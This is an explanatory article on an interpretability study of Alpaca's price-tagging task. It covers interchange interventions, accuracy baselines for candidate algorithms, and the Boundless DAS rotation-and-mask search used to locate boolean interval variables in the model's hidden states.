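# The boolean interval variables found in Alpaca's price-tagging task

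## The price-tagging task and the terms needed to follow the study

In the price-tagging task, a language model must answer yes or no to whether a given price lies between two stated amounts. One instruction is to "say yes only if it costs between 1.30 and 8.55 dollars" and otherwise to say no. The correct answer is then "Yes" for a price of 3.50 dollars and "No" for 9.50 dollars.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) used the task to study how Alpaca, an instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters, arrives at its answers. They reported evidence that Alpaca first computes two boolean (true/false) values, "the price is above the lower bound" and "the price is below the upper bound", and answers Yes when both are true. Their evidence came from replacing part of Alpaca's internal state on one prompt with the same part from another prompt, then checking whether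 the answer changed as it would if Alpaca used those two values.

The study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's answers by the computation inside it. Anyone who has the network's weights can list every multiplication behind an answer, and can read or change any number along the way, but a list of billions of operations is too long for a person to understand. People want a short procedure in familiar terms, and they risk accepting one that merely sounds right, which *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) calls a "just-so" story. This could easily happen with the price-tagging task. A program could compare the price with each bound in turn, or measure how far the price is from the midpoint of the two bounds, and give the same answers either way. Alpaca's answers alone therefore cannot show which procedure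 it uses, or whether it uses one that simple.

### Alpaca

Alpaca is an instruction-tuned model from March 2023. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word, or a single digit) in a very large body of text. A model with only this training is bad at doing what a user asks. Instruction tuning is a second, much shorter round of training on examples that pair an instruction with a suitable response. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, trained LLaMA-7B, which Meta had released shortly before, on 52,000 such pairs. They generated the pairs by giving text-davinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, examples from a set of 175 human-written pairs. Generating the data cost less than $500, and training took three hours on eight graphics processors.

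Alpaca performed surprisingly well for its price. In a blind comparison judged by five of the authors, it won 90 times and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 won 89 times. Taori and colleagues warned that this test was narrow and that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003. Alpaca is small and weak by 2026 standards.

Wu and colleagues used Alpaca off the shelf, with no further training on prices, so whatever procedure it uses for price tagging came from its general training. Earlier work with the same kind of method, by contrast, had examined small networks that researchers had trained for the task being studied.

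Alpaca has 32 layers and processes a prompt as a sequence of tokens. After each layer, it has a vector of 4,096 numbers, called a hidden state, at every token position. Each layer computes new hidden states from those of the previous layer, and the final layer's hidden state at the last position determines the next token. A site is one combination of layer and token position. A price-tagging prompt is about 80 tokens long, so there are about 2,500 sites where an experimenter can read or overwrite a hidden state.

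In such a model, a hidden state can depend only on its own token and earlier ones. The price comes after the two bounds in the prompt, so no site before the first digit of the price can hold the result of comparing the price with either bound.

### The prompt and its limits

The prompt follows the format of Alpaca's training data, which is documented in PyTorch's *AlpacaInstructTemplate*. The format starts with a fixed text introducing an instruction and an input, followed by labelled fields for the instruction, the input and the response. The instruction field contains the sentence with the two bounds, and the input field contains the price. The response field is left empty for the model's answer, which is a single token, "Yes" or "No".

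All three amounts have two decimals and lie between 0.00 and 9.99. Wu and colleagues drew them uniformly at random, but kept only brackets whose bounds were between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars apart. They set this limit because Alpaca made errors on narrower and wider brackets, and they wanted to explain regular behaviour.

Within the limits, Alpaca got 85% of the prompts right, on average over more than 300 samples of 1,000 prompts each. A model that always gave the same answer would be right at most about 75% of the time at any given bracket width, because the widest permitted bracket covers about three quarters of the price range and the narrowest about one quarter. The first author's later code tutorial, *Boundless DAS* by Wu (2023), reports 92% on 5,000 prompts for the same task and does not explain the difference. At either accuracy, the model makes a fair number of mistakes, so a procedure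 that always gives the right answer cannot describe it perfectly.

Wu and colleagues chose the price-tagging task because they needed one that a model could mostly do and that required at least one intermediate step. A question with a single bound, such as whether something costs more than 2.50 dollars, fails the second requirement because the comparison is itself the answer, so there is no separate intermediate value to look for. Finding a task that models could do was harder. They tried mathematics, logic, question answering and code on several open models of the time, including Vicuna, Dolly, StableLM and instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA and GPT-J. Models of 7 to 30 billion parameters mostly did badly on all of these.

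Price tagging was thus selected through a search, and the permitted brackets are those on which Alpaca did well. This selection doesn't favor any of the procedures being compared, since they all give correct answers, but it means the task can't be assumed to be typical of how Alpaca responded to users' instructions.

### Causal models and swapped values

In the study, a causal model consists of variables and rules that determine each variable's value from the values of others. Some variables are inputs, some are outputs, and the rest are intermediate. In an intervention, the experimenter overrides one of these rules by setting a variable to a chosen value, then lets everything downstream follow as usual. Both small algorithms and neural networks fit this description, with the numbers in a network's hidden states serving as its intermediate variables. An experimenter can therefore intervene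 on both in the same way and compare their outputs.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explained the method with the addition of three numbers, an example that works just as well without a network. An adding machine in a closed case, with one memory cell, might add the first two numbers, store the result in the cell, and then add the third. Or it might add the last two numbers, store that result, and then add the first. The display shows the same total either way, so nobody can tell from it which sum the machine stored.

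Now suppose we enter 1, 2, 3 and, before the machine finishes, replace the cell's content with what it held when the machine was working on 4, 5, 9. If the machine adds the first two numbers first, the cell now holds 4 + 5 = 9, and the display shows 9 + 3 = 12. If it adds the last two first, the cell now holds 5 + 9 = 14, and the display shows 1 + 14 = 15.

This operation is an interchange intervention. The machine is running the base input (1, 2, 3), and the source input (4, 5, 9) supplies the replacement value. The outcome is informative because neither 12 nor 15 is the correct total for either input, and a machine that did not use the cell would show neither number.

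One swap is rarely enough to distinguish the two hypotheses about the machine, though. With the 2021 paper's source numbers, 4, 5, 6, both hypotheses predict 12, since 9 + 3 and 1 + 11 are equal. Only a range of pairs will separate them reliably.

In the Alpaca study, the network corresponds to the machine, and part of the hidden state at one site corresponds to the memory cell. The hypotheses are candidate algorithms, which are small causal models with named intermediate variables. Each one solves the price-tagging task and may describe what the network does. Wu and colleagues tested four.

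### Scoring the swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the candidate algorithm predicts for the same swap. For a set $P$ of pairs, each with a base input $b$ and a source input $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{(b,s) \in P} \mathbf{1}\left[ N_s(b) = A_s(b) \right]$$

Here $N_s(b)$ is the network's answer on $b$ after it receives the internal value from $s$, and $A_s(b)$ is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap. The bracket equals 1 if the answers agree and 0 otherwise. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats each agreement as evidence for the algorithm. If the network and the algorithm agree on every possible pair, the algorithm is a correct simplification of the network, though perhaps not the only correct one.

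Scores below 1 are harder to interpret because in many swaps the algorithm predicts no change in the output. If the source for the adding machine is 2, 1, 8, its first two numbers add up to 3, as they do in 1, 2, 3, so the first hypothesis predicts that the display will still show 6. A machine with a disconnected cell would also pass this test. Such passes are common when the only possible answers are Yes and No, so an IIA of 0.5 may provide no evidence for the hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues guarded against this problem in their 2021 experiments by singling out the pairs for which the hypothesis predicts a changed output.

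An average can also hide a pattern in the failures. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, trained GPT-2-small, a 12-layer language model, on a logic formula of the form "(A and B) or C". At one site they obtained an IIA of about 0.78 for the hypothesis that the site held the formula's final value. The hypothesis held up well on inputs where "A and B" was false. On those inputs the formula reduces to C, so a site that tracks only C looks the same as one that tracks the final value. The hypothesis did worse on the other group of inputs, most of which had "A and B" true, so C alone no longer determined the final value.

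### Reading a value out of a hidden state

An easier way to look for something like the lower-bound variable, the true/false value "the price is above the lower bound", is to train a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from hidden states whether the price is above the bound. A successful probe shows that the hidden state contains enough information to tell, but not that the network uses that information. Even if the hidden state carried only the price and the lower bound, a capable probe might make the comparison on its own.

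In 2021, Geiger and colleagues built a tiny network to show that a probe can find information the network doesn't use. The network takes three numbers and has three internal cells. The first cell holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the last number. The output is a copy of the second cell, and the other two cells don't affect it. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers from the first cell without error, but a swap shows that the output doesn't depend on that cell. If the network runs on 1, 2, 3 and the first cell's value is replaced with the 9 from 4 + 5, the output stays at 6, whereas the hypothesis that the network adds the third number to the first cell predicts 12.

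The same paper also found this gap in BERT, an older language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The paper looked for the internal value that records how two noun phrases relate. Probes found that information at nearly every site examined, but swaps showed that only a few of those sites held it in a form that affected the answer. This gap is the main reason to give the Alpaca study more weight than a probing result with equally good numbers.

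### What "alignment" means here

Before running a swap, the experimenter has to specify which part of the network stands for which variable of a candidate algorithm. This pairing is called an alignment. In the Alpaca study, each part is a subspace of a hidden state, that is, some of the directions in the space of 4,096 numbers. Taori and colleagues used "alignment" in a separate sense, to do with human values, when they hoped that Alpaca would help research on the alignment of instruction-following models.

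An IIA score depends on both the algorithm and the alignment, so a poor score can mean that the algorithm is wrong or that the alignment matches its variables to the wrong parts of the network. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a two-neuron network that computes logical AND without error. The network fails a swap test when each variable is assigned to one neuron, but passes when the same two neurons are described in rotated coordinates. With 4,096 numbers per hidden state, testing pairings by hand is impractical, so Wu and colleagues used gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to search for a suitable rotation and the number of coordinates to swap. They named this method Boundless DAS (distributed alignment search).

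## Four candidate algorithms and what each predicts when values are swapped

The four candidate algorithms that Wu and colleagues tested all start from the lower bound $L$, the upper bound $U$ and the price $X$, but they compute different intermediate values.

### The candidates

The lower-bound candidate has a single intermediate variable, $P$, which is true when the price is above the lower bound. Its last step combines $P$ with a direct comparison of the price and the upper bound:

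$$P = (X > L), \qquad \text{Yes if } P \text{ is true and } X < U$$

The two-bound candidate turns the second comparison into a variable of its own, $Q$, so that the last step only has to join two true/false values with a logical AND:

$$P = (X > L), \qquad Q = (X < U), \qquad \text{Yes if } P \wedge Q$$

The midpoint candidate finds the middle of the bracket, then compares the price's distance from it with half the bracket's width:

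$$M = \frac{L+U}{2}, \qquad \text{Yes if } |X - M| \le \frac{U-L}{2}$$

For example, bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 have a midpoint of 6.00 and a half-width of 2.50. A price of 4.00 is 2.00 from the midpoint, which is less than 2.50, so the answer is Yes.

The bracket candidate does no arithmetic before the last step. It combines the two bounds into one value, $B = (L, U)$, and the last step checks whether the price lies between them. In the paper, the four candidates are called Left Boundary, Left and Right Boundary, Mid-point Distance and Bracket Identity.

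The four algorithms are equivalent on ordinary prompts, because a price within half a width of the midpoint lies between $M - \frac{U-L}{2}$, which is $L$, and $M + \frac{U-L}{2}$, which is $U$. The only exception is a price exactly equal to a bound, where "above" and "at most" give different results. With amounts in whole cents, that happens in about two of every thousand prompts.

The lower-bound and two-bound candidates are also compatible. The two-bound candidate contains everything in the lower-bound candidate and adds the claim that the comparison with the upper bound is represented at its own location in the network, so if it describes Alpaca correctly, the lower-bound candidate does too. But a good score for the lower-bound candidate doesn't show how Alpaca checks the upper bound, which is why Wu and colleagues call that candidate "sub-optimal".

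### How a swap gets its predicted answer

Each test case consists of a base input, a source input, the variable to swap, and a label. The label is the candidate algorithm's answer after the swap, computed without using Alpaca. In the predictions below, $b$ marks the base's amounts and $s$ the source's.

| Swapped value | The candidate predicts Yes when |
|---|---|
| Lower-bound variable | $X_s > L_s$ and $X_b < U_b$ |
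| Upper-bound variable | $X_b > L_b$ and $X_s < U_s$ |
| Midpoint | $\lvert X_b - M_s \rvert \le (U_b - L_b)/2$ |
| Bracket | $L_s < X_b < U_s$ |

The lower-bound row applies to both candidates that have a lower-bound variable, so swapping that variable can't tell them apart. Only swapping the upper-bound variable tests the two-bound candidate's extra claim.

Wu and colleagues work through one pair in their appendix. The base has bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 1.50. The source has bounds of 3.50 and 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct answer is No for both, since the base price is too low and the source price is too high. Swapping the lower-bound variable replaces the base's false with the source's true, because 9.50 is above 3.50. The base price of 1.50 is still below 7.50, so both conditions now hold and the predicted answer is Yes.

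As with the adding machine, the predicted answer is wrong for both inputs. A network that ignored the swap would answer No, and so would one that copied the source's answer.

The pair also distinguishes the true/false variable from the amounts used to compute it. If the swapped subspace held the price itself, the network would compare 9.50 with the base bounds and answer No. This alternative is plausible at tokens in or after the price, where the network could well store the price as a number. If the subspace held the lower bound as an amount, the network would compare 1.50 with 3.50 and also answer No. The lower-bound candidate predicts that the source's amounts don't matter once the comparison is done, so a source with a bracket from 0.50 to 3.50 and a price of 2.00 should have exactly the same effect as the one in the paper's example.

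### Pairs on which the candidates disagree

In the paper's example, the midpoint candidate predicts No because 1.50 is 4.50 away from the source's midpoint of 6.00, which is more than the base's half-width of 2.50. The bracket candidate also predicts No because 1.50 lies outside the source's bracket. So the lower-bound swap should change Alpaca's answer, and the other two swaps should not.

An example of the reverse situation has a base with bounds of 2.50 and 7.50 and a price of 3.00, and a source with bounds of 4.00 and 9.00 and a price of 5.00. Both correct answers are Yes. Both prices are above their lower bounds, so swapping the lower-bound variable replaces true with true and the prediction stays Yes. Swapping in the source's midpoint of 6.50 changes the prediction to No, because the base price is 3.50 away from it, more than the half-width of 2.50. Swapping the bracket also gives No,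 since 3.00 is below 4.00.

Neither pair distinguishes the midpoint swap from the bracket swap, because the base and source brackets are equally wide in both examples and the two swaps therefore predict the same answer. To tell them apart, we need brackets of different widths. For example, the base could have a bracket from 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 5.50, and the source a bracket from 2.00 to 5.00 and a price of 6.00. The midpoint swap predicts Yes because 5.50 is 2.00 away from the source's midpoint of 3.50, which is within the base's half-width of 2.50. The bracket swap predicts No because 5.50 is above the source's upper bound of 5.00.

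| | Base 2.50–7.50, price 1.50; source 3.50–8.50, price 9.50 | Base 2.50–7.50, price 3.00; source 4.00–9.00, price 5.00 | Base 2.50–7.50, price 5.50; source 2.00–5.00, price 6.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, base | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correct answer, source | No | Yes | No |
| After lower-bound swap | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After upper-bound swap | No | Yes | No |
| After midpoint swap | No | No | Yes |
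| After bracket swap | No | No | No |

Wu and colleagues tested the midpoint candidate only by swapping its midpoint. The same algorithm also computes a distance, $|X - M|$, which one could swap instead. In the pair with prices of 3.00 and 5.00, the source's distance is 1.50, which is less than 2.50, so a distance swap predicts Yes where the midpoint swap predicts No. A poor score for the midpoint therefore doesn't rule out that Alpaca measures how far the price is from the middle.

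The bracket candidate's score needs similar caution. Alpaca must hold the bounds somewhere to do the task. Replacing everything it holds at the tokens of both bounds before the first layer would be equivalent to typing in different bounds, so the bracket candidate's predictions would be correct as often as Alpaca's answers to ordinary prompts. It is not known whether the bracket also exists as a single swappable value later in the computation. Wu and colleagues searched one token position at a time, from the token just before the price to the end of the prompt. A midpoint or a bracket depends only on the bounds, so Alpaca could hold either at an earlier token, which their search did not cover. Alpaca cannot compare the price with the bounds until the price appears. The four scores therefore compare the candidates at the sites where the lower-bound and two-bound candidates had the best chance.

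Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many algorithms could solve the task and that they tested only some of them. *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), Stanford NLP's blog post about the study, lists as a limitation that the experimenter has to know the algorithms beforehand. They left out an algorithm with a single three-valued variable, which records whether the price is below, inside or above the bracket. They also left out a subspace that holds the finished answer, though that is hardly an algorithm. Swapping either would make Alpaca give the source's answer. Hidden states near the end of a prompt could easily contain such a value, so we need to know how well it would score if someone mistook it for the lower-bound variable.

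### The nine pairs of regions

For the lower-bound swap, the prediction depends only on whether each price is below, inside or above its own bracket, which gives nine combinations. How to interpret a given score depends on how often each combination occurs in the test set.

The paper does not document this balance, but a later code notebook from the same group, *An Exploration on Voting Mechanisms* (Wu, Du and Pimentel, 2023), includes a sampler for lower-bound swaps. The sampler first draws the label, Yes or No with equal odds. It then picks one of the region pairs that lead to that label, again with equal odds, and chooses prices that fall in those regions. Each of the four pairs that lead to Yes therefore makes up one eighth of the sample, and each of the five that lead to No makes up one tenth.

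The last two columns of the table below show whether two possible false positives would match the prediction. One is a swap that has no effect on the answer, and the other is a subspace that carries the source's final answer. Both columns assume that the network answers ordinary prompts correctly.

| Base price | Source price | Base answer | Source answer | Predicted after lower-bound swap | Share of sample | Swap with no effect | Source's final answer |
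|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below | Below | No | No | No | 10% | match | match |
| Below | Inside | No | Yes | Yes | 12.5% | miss | match |
| Below | Above | No | No | Yes | 12.5% | miss | miss |
| Inside | Below | Yes | No | No | 10% | miss | match |
| Inside | Inside | Yes | Yes | Yes | 12.5% | match | match |
| Inside | Above | Yes | No | Yes | 12.5% | match | miss |
| Above | Below | No | No | No | 10% | match | match |
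| Above | Inside | No | Yes | No | 10% | match | miss |
| Above | Above | No | No | No | 10% | match | match |

A swap with no effect matches the prediction on two of the four pairs labelled Yes, and on four of the five labelled No. Since the two labels are equally common, its expected IIA is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{2}{4} + \frac{4}{5}\right) = 0.65$$

A subspace that carries the source's final answer also matches on two of the four Yes pairs and four of the five No pairs, though not the same ones, so it too scores 0.65. The baseline on this sampler should therefore be 0.65 rather than the 0.50 that an always-Yes or always-No network would get, because a subspace can score well above 0.50 without containing anything like the lower-bound variable.

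A swap with no effect fails when the base price is below its bracket and the source price is inside or above its own, and when the base price is inside and the source price is below. A subspace that holds the source's answer passes two of those three tests, failing only when the base price is below and the source price is above. It also fails when the base price is inside and the source price is above, and when the base price is above and the source price is inside.

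Both incorrect algorithms fail on only one combination, a base price below its bracket with a source price above. The paper uses this combination as its example, with prices of 1.50 and 9.50. The pair with prices of 3.00 and 5.00, which separated the lower-bound variable from the midpoint and the bracket, doesn't expose either failure, because both prices are inside their brackets and everything in the table's last two columns matches. A test set needs a mixture of pairs because different pairs reveal different mistakes.

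The source's-answer column describes a subspace that stores Yes or No, but also one that contains both bound variables, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ together gives $P_s \wedge Q_s$, the source's answer. So a subspace can hold the right information and still score only 0.65 if the search has failed to separate the lower-bound variable from the upper-bound variable. Swapping a stored distance from the midpoint also gives the source's answer whenever the two brackets are equally wide. A subspace that scores far above 0.65 on lower-bound swaps is therefore unlikely to be carrying the distance, which partly makes up for the lack of a direct test.

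A third impostor does better than either of these. Imagine a subspace that, when swapped, makes the network answer Yes whenever the source price is above its lower bound, whatever the base's upper bound. The comparison is the right one, but it feeds straight into the answer, and the AND is missing. It matches on all four Yes pairs. Of the five No pairs it matches on the three with a source price below the bracket and fails on the two where the base price is above its bracket and the source price is not below:

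$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{4}{4} + \frac{3}{5}\right) = 0.80$$

Although the predicted answer is No in every row with a base price above the bracket, these rows are useful for checking that a true lower-bound variable can't produce a Yes by itself.

### What the reference scores apply to

These figures are calculated for the sampler printed in the notebook, and they apply to other experiments only to the extent that those experiments have the same balance. The printed function draws two source inputs from the same region for each base, for experiments that swap at two token positions at once. The notebook imports its one-source sampler from a separate file. The calculation assumes that both samplers use the same balance, which seems likely because the names match closely, but the printed code does not confirm it.

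The result doesn't depend much on the exact balance. If all nine pairs were equally common, a swap with no effect and a subspace with the source's answer would each score 6/9, or 0.67. If every bracket ran from 2.50 to 7.50 and prices fell anywhere in the range, about a quarter of prices would be below, half inside and a quarter above, and both scores would be about 0.69. When test cases for the two-bound candidate swap the upper-bound variable, the table is mirrored, with "below" and "above" exchanged, and a mirrored sampler would give 0.65 again.

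Alpaca's mistakes lower the figure slightly. When Alpaca gets the base prompt wrong, a swap with no effect leaves the wrong answer in place, which turns matches into misses and vice versa. If mistakes are spread evenly across the nine pairs, the score after a swap with no effect would be 0.63 at the 92% accuracy in Wu's tutorial and just over 0.60 at the paper's 85%.

One result in the notebook fits the calculation, apparently by accident. Wu, Du and Pimentel trained a rotation for lower-bound swaps at token position 78, but the test code applies it at position 75, where it scored 0.64. There is no particular reason to expect a rotation fitted to one position to pick out the right directions at another, so the swap should have little effect. The score alone can't confirm this, because a subspace containing the source's answer would give nearly the same one.

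Scores near the top of the scale are more informative. In his tutorial, Wu trained and tested a lower-bound swap at one site and reported an IIA of 0.96 on 1,000 held-out pairs. If those pairs followed the printed balance, one eighth of them combined a base price below its bracket with a source price above. Even if all the failures fell on that combination, they would make up only 4 of its 12.5 percentage points, so Alpaca gave the predicted Yes on at least two thirds of these pairs, where the correct answer to both prompts is No. The same reasoning applies to the missing AND. The two rows that expose it make up 20% of the sample, so Alpaca must have answered No on at least four fifths of them. None of the three impostors could produce these results.

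The paper's baselines do not quite match 0.65. Wu and colleagues replaced the learned rotation with a random one and report an IIA of about 0.50 for the lower-bound and two-bound candidates and about 0.60 for the midpoint and bracket candidates. They attribute the higher pair of baselines to how often a swap changes the label. By that reasoning, a swap with no effect would score 0.50 only if the expected answer changed in half of the test cases, but it changes in only 35% of those drawn by the notebook's sampler. Perhaps the paper used a different balance, or perhaps random swaps disturbed Alpaca's answers. Wu describes the tutorial's dataset as the same one the paper used, which makes the second explanation more likely but doesn't settle the question.

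## How the subspace search was run on Alpaca

Boundless DAS has to search for the part of a hidden state that holds the lower-bound variable, because nothing in Alpaca's weights labels it. It repeatedly swaps some part of the hidden state between two prompts, checks how likely Alpaca then is to give the answer that the candidate algorithm predicts, and adjusts which part it swaps to make that answer more likely. Wu and colleagues ran this search separately at every site they examined.

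### One training step

Training uses the same kind of labelled pairs as testing. In the notebook on voting mechanisms, Wu and colleagues require every prompt to be 82 tokens long, so a position number refers to the same part of the prompt in both inputs.

Alpaca processes both prompts, and the program takes the hidden states $h_b$ from the base and $h_s$ from the source at the chosen site. It multiplies both by the same 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $R$. $R$ must be orthogonal, so it preserves all lengths and angles, as a rotation does. Each coordinate after the rotation is a weighted mix of the original coordinates, as Stanford NLP explains. The rotation loses no information because its inverse restores the original numbers exactly.

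A mask $m$, a list of 4,096 weights between 0 and 1, sets how much each rotated coordinate takes from the source. The program then rotates the mixture back and puts it in place of the base's hidden state:

$$h' = R^{-1}\big((1-m)\circ R\,h_b + m\circ R\,h_s\big)$$

The symbol $\circ$ stands for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. A weight of 1 copies the source's value, a weight of 0 keeps the base's value, and a weight of 0.5 averages the two.

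Alpaca's remaining layers then finish the computation. The swap has changed only one token's hidden state at one layer, so these layers can still read the base's price and bounds at other tokens. The program then computes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability Alpaca gives to the predicted answer. If the predicted answer is Yes, the loss is 1.61 when Alpaca gives Yes a probability of 20% and 0.11 when it gives Yes 90%.

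Gradient descent then makes a small change to $R$ and $m$ that lowers the loss. Alpaca's weights stay frozen. The printout in Wu's tutorial lists 0 trainable numbers in the language model and 16,777,218 in the swap, which is 4,096 squared plus two for the mask. Training therefore can't teach Alpaca to compare prices, although a search this flexible might still rely on accidental properties of the network.

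The number of parameters overstates the flexibility somewhat. Once every mask weight is 0 or 1, only the subspace that the swapped coordinates span makes a difference, as sfeucht, in *What is DAS doing?*, shows with a hidden state of four numbers. Suppose the base is $(a,b,c,d)$, the source is $(e,f,g,h)$, and the second and third coordinates hold the variable. A rotation can move those two to the front, where the program swaps them before rotating back, and the result is $(a,f,g,d)$. The same result comes from a projection $P$ onto the subspace, without any mention of a rotation:

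$$h' = (I-P)\,h_b + P\,h_s$$

Two rotations that pick out the same subspace thus produce the same swap. Choosing a 205-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space takes about 800,000 independent numbers, and a 410-dimensional one takes about 1.5 million. Either is still a lot to fit with 20,000 training pairs.

### A variable spread over two coordinates

A toy network with a hidden state of two numbers shows why the rotation is necessary. Let $P$ and $Q$ again be the lower-bound and upper-bound variables, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and suppose the network stores

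$$h_1 = P - Q, \qquad h_2 = P + Q$$

It answers Yes when $h_2$ is above 1.5, which happens only when both variables are true. Neither coordinate holds $P$ by itself.

In the paper's example pair, the base price is below its bracket ($P=0$, $Q=1$) and the source price is above its bracket ($P=1$, $Q=0$). Replacing the base's lower-bound variable $P$ with the source's makes both variables 1, so the model should answer Yes.

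| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1 | 1 | No |
| Source | 1 | 1 | No |
| Base with the source's $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Base with the source's $h_2$ | −1 | 1 | No |
| Base with both | 1 | 1 | No |
| Base with the source's first rotated coordinate | 0 | 2 | Yes |

No swap of the original coordinates gives the predicted answer. A rotation by 45 degrees produces new coordinates that do separate the variables:

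$$y_1 = \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,P, \qquad y_2 = \frac{h_2-h_1}{\sqrt2} = \sqrt2\,Q$$

In these coordinates the base is $(0,\ 1.41)$ and the source is $(1.41,\ 0)$. Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives $(1.41,\ 1.41)$, and rotating back gives $(0,\ 2)$. The toy network has this same hidden state on an ordinary prompt with the price inside the bracket.

Gradient descent can find this angle from a poor start. If the program swaps along a direction at angle $\theta$ to the first axis, the second coordinate for this pair becomes $1+\sin 2\theta$. This is 1 at 0 degrees and increases with the angle up to 45 degrees, so the loss falls as the direction turns.

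The toy network gives the predicted answer on all nine combinations of price regions for any angle between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees. At 30 degrees, the swapped coordinate is about $1.37P - 0.37Q$, which includes some of the upper-bound variable, yet the IIA is still 1. A perfect score therefore shows that a direction works, but not that it contains only the intended variable.

### How the mask becomes sharp

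The rotation leaves open how many coordinates to swap. When Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS, they set this number by hand and tried several values. Boundless DAS learns it through a movable cutoff in the mask. For a variable that occupies the rotated coordinates from $a$ to $e$, the weight of coordinate $k$ is

$$m_k = \sigma\!\left(\frac{k-a}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{e-k}{\beta}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

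The first variable starts at $a=0$. When a candidate has two variables, the second cutoff is twice the first, so both variables have the same width and neither can take up more than half of the hidden state.

The temperature $\beta$ controls how gradual the edges are. With a hard cutoff, moving the edge from 300.0 to 300.4 would change nothing, and gradient descent would get no signal about whether to widen or narrow the subspace. A high temperature spreads the edge over many coordinates, so a small move changes the answer slightly. Training starts at 50 and ends at 0.1. For a cutoff at 300, the weights are:

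| Rotated coordinate | $\beta=50$ | $\beta=5$ | $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 290 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 299 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| 301 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| 310 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At the start, coordinates 290 and 310 are each about half base and half source. By the end, the program swaps one completely and leaves the other alone. For the final test, it also rounds every weight to 0 or 1, so the reported scores come from true swaps.

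In the public notebooks, the temperature falls in equal steps and drops below 5 only in the last tenth of training, so most of the learning happens while the subspace's boundary is still soft.

### Settings and cost

The table compares the study's settings with those in Wu's tutorial, which repeats one search on a smaller scale. An epoch is one pass through the training pairs, and the learning rate sets the size of each training update.

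| | Study | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Held-out test pairs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Epochs | 3 | 3 |
| Pairs per update | 64 | 64 |
| Learning rate, rotation | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Learning rate, cutoff | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Time per search | about 1.5 hours | about 23 minutes |

Under the study's settings, each search makes roughly 940 updates. Every 200 training steps, the program measured IIA on a separate set of 200 pairs. It kept the rotation with the highest IIA and then tested it on the 1,000 test pairs. Using separate pairs to choose the rotation keeps that choice from inflating the test score.

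Wu and colleagues searched layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They added the token just before the price as a control. This control is weaker for the midpoint and bracket candidates, because Alpaca could already represent either value at that token. Layer numbers may differ by one between the study and the notebooks, because the paper's simplified pseudocode makes the swap before the numbered layer and the notebooks make it after.

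There are about a dozen tokens from the price to the end, so the grid has around 90 sites, fewer than 4% of all the sites in a prompt. Testing four candidates with three random seeds for each site takes roughly 1,000 searches. Each search fits on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. All the experiments took about two weeks on 16 of these processors, enough for about 3,600 searches.

The size of the rotation matrix is also why each search covered a single token. The number of entries grows with the square of the number of coordinates, and keeping the matrix orthogonal during training requires several copies in memory. Ten tokens together would have 40,960 coordinates, and their matrix would have more than 1.6 billion entries, too many for one A100. If Alpaca spreads a variable across several tokens so that changing any one of them has little effect, this search would miss it. The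 total size of the language model matters less. Bloom has 176 billion parameters, but its hidden states have 14,336 numbers, so a single-token rotation would need only about 205 million parameters.

### Reporting the best of three seeds

A random seed sets the starting point of a search and, here, also the training pairs. Wu and colleagues ran three seeds for each experiment and reported the one with the highest IIA. They argued that the goal of the method is to find the best attainable alignment, and that gradient descent sometimes gets stuck before reaching it.

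Taking the best of three seeds is a reasonable way to find out whether a suitable subspace exists. If one run finds a subspace that works on new pairs, that subspace exists even if the other two runs fail. But taking the best score also biases the results upward. Suppose all three seeds at a site find subspaces with a true IIA of 0.85. On 1,000 test pairs, chance typically moves each measured score by about 0.011, so the highest of the three would average about 0.86.

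The effect could be much larger at sites where training is erratic. Runs that scored 0.60, 0.62 and 0.85 would appear in the results as 0.85, just like three runs that all scored 0.85. The paper doesn't report the spread between seeds, so readers can't tell how reliably the search succeeds at a given site. All four candidates got the same three attempts, so comparisons between them are fairer than the individual scores.

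### The width of the learned subspaces

Wu and colleagues sampled 100 runs to see how many coordinates each variable took up, and grouped the runs by whether the cutoff had shrunk to zero. In the runs where it had not, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the hidden state, or about 205 to 410 coordinates. IIA rose quickly in these runs and stayed steady as the subspace narrowed, so the search could drop most of the coordinates it swapped at first without losing accuracy.

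The percentages may be double the true values, because the accompanying graph uses a scale on which 1 stands for half of the hidden state. If Wu and colleagues read 5 to 10% off that scale, the widths would be about 102 to 205 coordinates.

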